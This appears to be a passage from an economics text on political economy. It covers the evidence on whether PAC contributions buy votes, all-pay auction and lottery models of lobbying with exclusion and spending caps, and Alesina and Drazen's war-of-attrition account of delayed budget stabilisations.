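Firms may give little because contributions have little effect. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. About three quarters of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction.

Such studies are difficult because groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look more influential than it is. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994. They used scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, which show on a scale of 0 to 100 how often each member voted as the Chamber wanted.

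| Comparison | Effect of $60,000 more from business | Effect of $50,000 more from unions |
|---|---|---|
| Between members, allowing for party and district voting patterns | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Within the same district over time, allowing for party | +0.4 points | −2.2 points |
| Within the same member's career | +0.1 points | −0.7 points |

Neither effect in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero, but replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.

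Besides voting in the full House, a legislator can help a donor by amending a bill in committee or calling a regulator. Hansen and Park (1995), cited by Ansolabehere and colleagues, studied firms that asked the American government for duties on cheap or subsidised imports. An industry's total PAC contributions typically had no effect on its chance of a favourable decision. These decisions are more like the import-licence example than votes in Congress are, but officials have to follow legal criteria that leave less room for favours.

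Thomas Stratmann, however, estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry made the recipient almost certain to vote for its subsidy in 1985. The subsidy won by 267 votes to 146, but he estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the contributions. The $192,000 in the first table is $3,000 for each of the 64 extra votes.

A firm that treats contributions as an investment should keep giving until another $1,000 raises its expected gain by less than $1,000. For a policy worth $1 billion to the firm, that point comes when another $1,000 raises the chance of getting the policy by less than one in a million. Low spending is reasonable if contributions are that ineffective. If Stratmann was right that $3,000 buys a vote, low spending is harder to explain, because other industries passed up extremely cheap votes.

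Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most donors are not investing. In 2000, roughly 21 million individuals gave an average of $115 each, which made up about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised. Gifts of that size are too small for donors to expect a private favour in return. These people probably gave because they cared about the election or because a friend asked them to, much as they might give to a charity. Between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending roughly doubled after inflation but showed no trend as a share of national income, which is consistent with people giving more as they become richer.

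The consumption motive explains small personal gifts better than business contributions. Business PACs give more to committee chairs and likely winners, as investors would. Free riding and weak influence over votes together seem the most plausible explanation for why these PACs give so little. Both reduce a firm's return from its own contribution, even when the policy is very valuable to its industry.

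### Excluding the keenest lobbyist

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, show that a politician who wants to raise as much money as possible can do better by excluding the lobbyist who values the prize most. They model lobbying as an all-pay auction because a politician who refunded the losers' contributions would make it obvious that the prize was for sale.

Suppose three firms value a licence at 100, 50 and 49. In the all-pay auction, the third firm spends nothing and the other two spend 37.5 in total on average. If the politician excludes the strongest firm, the remaining two are almost equal and spend

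49 × (50 + 49) / (2 × 50) = 48.5.

The politician gains 11, but the licence now goes to a firm that values it at no more than 50.

Excluding the strongest firm is only worthwhile if the highest spender must win. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, suggest another rule, under which the strongest firm wins only if it outspends every rival by a set margin. With a margin of just under 50, the strongest firm spends nearly 50 more and its rivals behave as before, so total spending rises to about 87.5. Gale and Stegeman prove that under the best rule of this kind, a politician should never exclude the strongest firm, though excluding some of the others may help. The rule also makes the sale less obvious, because the highest spender sometimes loses. But it requires the politician to know how much the two strongest firms value the prize and to treat them differently.

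*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang 2002) shows that excluding the strongest lobbyist from a lottery contest never raises total spending. If three lobbyists value the prize at 100, 50 and 49, all of them take part and spend 39.7 in total. Without the strongest, the other two spend only 24.7. Weaker lobbyists already compete in a lottery, so removing the favourite encourages them less than it would in an all-pay auction.

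A politician can still gain by excluding a strong bidder when luck plays only a small part, since average spending can then match that of the all-pay auction, as Ewerhart showed. The politician therefore has more reason to exclude such a bidder from a precisely scored competition than from one in which luck matters more.

### Caps that raise spending

A cap on what each firm may spend can also increase total spending. Che and Gale analyse an all-pay auction with such a cap between two firms that value the prize differently. The table applies their results to values of 100 and 50 and compares them with a lottery contest under the same cap.

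| Cap per firm | Total, all-pay auction | Stronger firm's chance, all-pay auction | Total, lottery contest | Stronger firm's chance, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75% | 33.3 | 67% |
| 30 | 37.5 | 75% | 33.3 | 67% |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 33.3 | 67% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 31.6 | 63% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% |

Without a cap, the weaker firm stays out half the time. With a cap of 24, the stronger firm can't outspend a rival that spends the full 24. If both spend 24, the ministry tosses a coin, giving the weaker firm an even chance of winning 50. That chance is worth 25, slightly more than the 24 it costs, so the weaker firm always takes part. The stronger firm's average spending falls from 25 to 24, but the weaker firm's rises from 12.5 to 24.

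In this example, any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises the total, and any cap below 18.75 lowers it. With a cap of 24, the average value of the licence to its winner falls from 87.5 to 75, because the weaker firm wins more often. Che and Gale note that this need not be bad for society. If one side is a company and the other is a consumers' group weakened by free riding, a cap may help the side with more at stake overall.

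A cap can also bring in additional firms. Suppose a third firm values the licence at 49. It would spend nothing without a cap, but under a cap of 15 all three firms can profitably spend the full 15, for a total of 45.

Fang shows that a cap cannot raise total spending in a two-firm lottery contest. With a cap of 20, the stronger firm cuts its spending from 22.2 to 20, and the weaker firm raises its spending only from 11.1 to 11.6. The weaker firm was already competing, so the cap does not draw it into the contest as it does in the auction.

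The result also depends on the cap being strict. A comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying* considers caps that firms can exceed at a higher cost, for instance by helping a candidate in a less efficient way. If the higher cost is the same for both firms, their relative strengths do not change. Each firm adjusts its contributions to keep its average cost the same, so the two still pay 37.5 in total, although less of this may reach the politician.

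Che and Gale mention that spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions, but they do not treat this as proof that the limits caused the growth. So few PAC contributions were near the limit in 2000 that a binding cap is unlikely to explain it.

Limits could increase spending in a war of attrition. Suppose that one of two firms values the prize at 50 and would normally leave at once. If the ministry announces that it will toss a coin after 24 days to choose the winner, both firms will stay until then and spend 48 between them.

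### Waiting for someone else to pay

Governments often run large deficits for years after everyone agrees the deficits must end. A stabilisation is a policy change that closes a large deficit, and often also ends high inflation. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) explains the delay as a war of attrition between groups that each want the other to pay.

In France in 1922, the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while the Socialists wanted a tax on capital and a more progressive income tax. The two parties blocked the proposal, and eighteen months of inaction followed while inflation rose and capital left the country. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the budget in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924. It raised taxes on people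 with moderate incomes and cut them for the richest. Britain also had a large deficit after the First World War, but the Conservatives were strong enough to close it quickly on their own terms.

In the model, two groups share a country whose tax revenue has fallen. Until they agree on new taxes, the government covers part of the shortfall through inflation, which works like a harmful tax, and borrows the rest. Either group can end the delay by agreeing to pay a share α of the new taxes, where α is more than one half, leaving the other group to pay 1 − α. Each group knows how much inflation hurts its own members but not how much it hurts the other group.

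Let g be the fraction of the shortfall covered by inflation, i the interest rate, and θ the extra harm that each unit of inflation tax does to a group. Let λ be the rate at which the group expects its rival to concede. The group gives in when

λ(2α − 1) = g i (θ + ½ − α).

The left side is the expected gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the cost, both as a fraction of the total tax bill.

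Suppose the future taxes are worth 100 today, the loser will pay 75 of them, the interest rate is 5 percent, and inflation covers half of the shortfall. For a group with θ = 1, waiting another year has these effects:

| Effect of waiting a year | Cost to the group |
|---|---|
| Its half of the inflation tax | 1.25 |
| Extra harm from inflation | 2.50 |
| Its share of the additional debt | 1.88 |
| New taxes it does not yet have to pay | −3.75 |
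| Total | 1.88 |

If the rival concedes, the group pays 25 instead of 75 and so gains 50. It therefore waits as long as it thinks the rival's chance of conceding is at least 3.75 percent per year. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that inflation does not hurt the other very badly. The group with the higher θ eventually gives in.

Alesina and Drazen show that both disagreement and uncertainty are necessary for delay in this model. If the groups shared the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting. If each knew the other's costs, the one that inflation hurt more would concede at once. The model also has equilibria in which one group gives in immediately, but Alesina and Drazen set these aside because they want to explain delay.

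A more equal division of the taxes shortens the wait. If the loser paid 60 instead of 75, winning would be worth only 20, and the group in the example would give in unless its rival had at least an 11.25 percent chance per year of conceding. Relying more on inflation also leads to earlier reform. If inflation covered the whole shortfall, the required chance would double from 3.75 to 7.5 percent. This may explain why governments sometimes end extreme inflation sooner than moderate inflation. Indexation, which automatically raises wages and other payments along with prices, delays reform by making inflation easier to live with.

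An election can end the wait by making reform harder for the losing side to block. Foreign aid that strengthens one side can also settle the dispute, but aid that makes life easier for everyone lets both sides hold out longer.

### Evidence from budget crises

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested some of these predictions on a large sample of rich and developing countries from 1960 to 2003. They defined a budget crisis as a deficit above 4.75 percent of national product and an inflation crisis as inflation above about 14 percent a year. A quarter of their observations were above each threshold. They estimated how much a crisis changed the deficit or inflation afterwards.

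| Fall after a crisis, in percentage points | Directly elected president | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit, after one year | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Deficit, after four years | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Inflation, after one year | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| Inflation, after four years | 24.7 | 11.0 |

Deficits also fell faster when the governing party controlled the legislature and when other institutions constrained the government less. International Monetary Fund programmes had a weak effect at best. These results fit the idea that reform comes sooner when opponents are less able to block it. Alesina and colleagues caution that such governments are not necessarily better, because they may also be better able to make the losing group pay most of the cost.

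A fall in the deficit after a crisis is weak evidence for a war of attrition, because an unusually high deficit often shrinks without any political settlement. The difference between political systems is more informative, but a powerful president might cut deficits faster simply because fewer people have to approve the budget, whether or not any group is waiting for another to concede.

Hamann and Prati (2002) studied waiting more directly. They found that in countries with inflation above 40 percent, stabilisation did not become more likely as time passed. Alesina and colleagues had expected that it would, and they accept Hamann and Prati's suggestion that indexation may have made inflation easier to bear.

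But Alesina and Drazen's formula implies that the chance of a concession should fall over time, as it does when lobbying firms have private costs. In the numerical example, a group with θ = 1.5 concedes when the chance drops below 6.25 percent a year, whereas a group with θ = 1 waits until it drops below 3.75 percent. Hamann and Prati's finding is therefore not evidence against the model. A falling chance would not be strong evidence for it either, because countries where reform is easy tend to reform first, which leaves the harder cases among the countries that still have high inflation.
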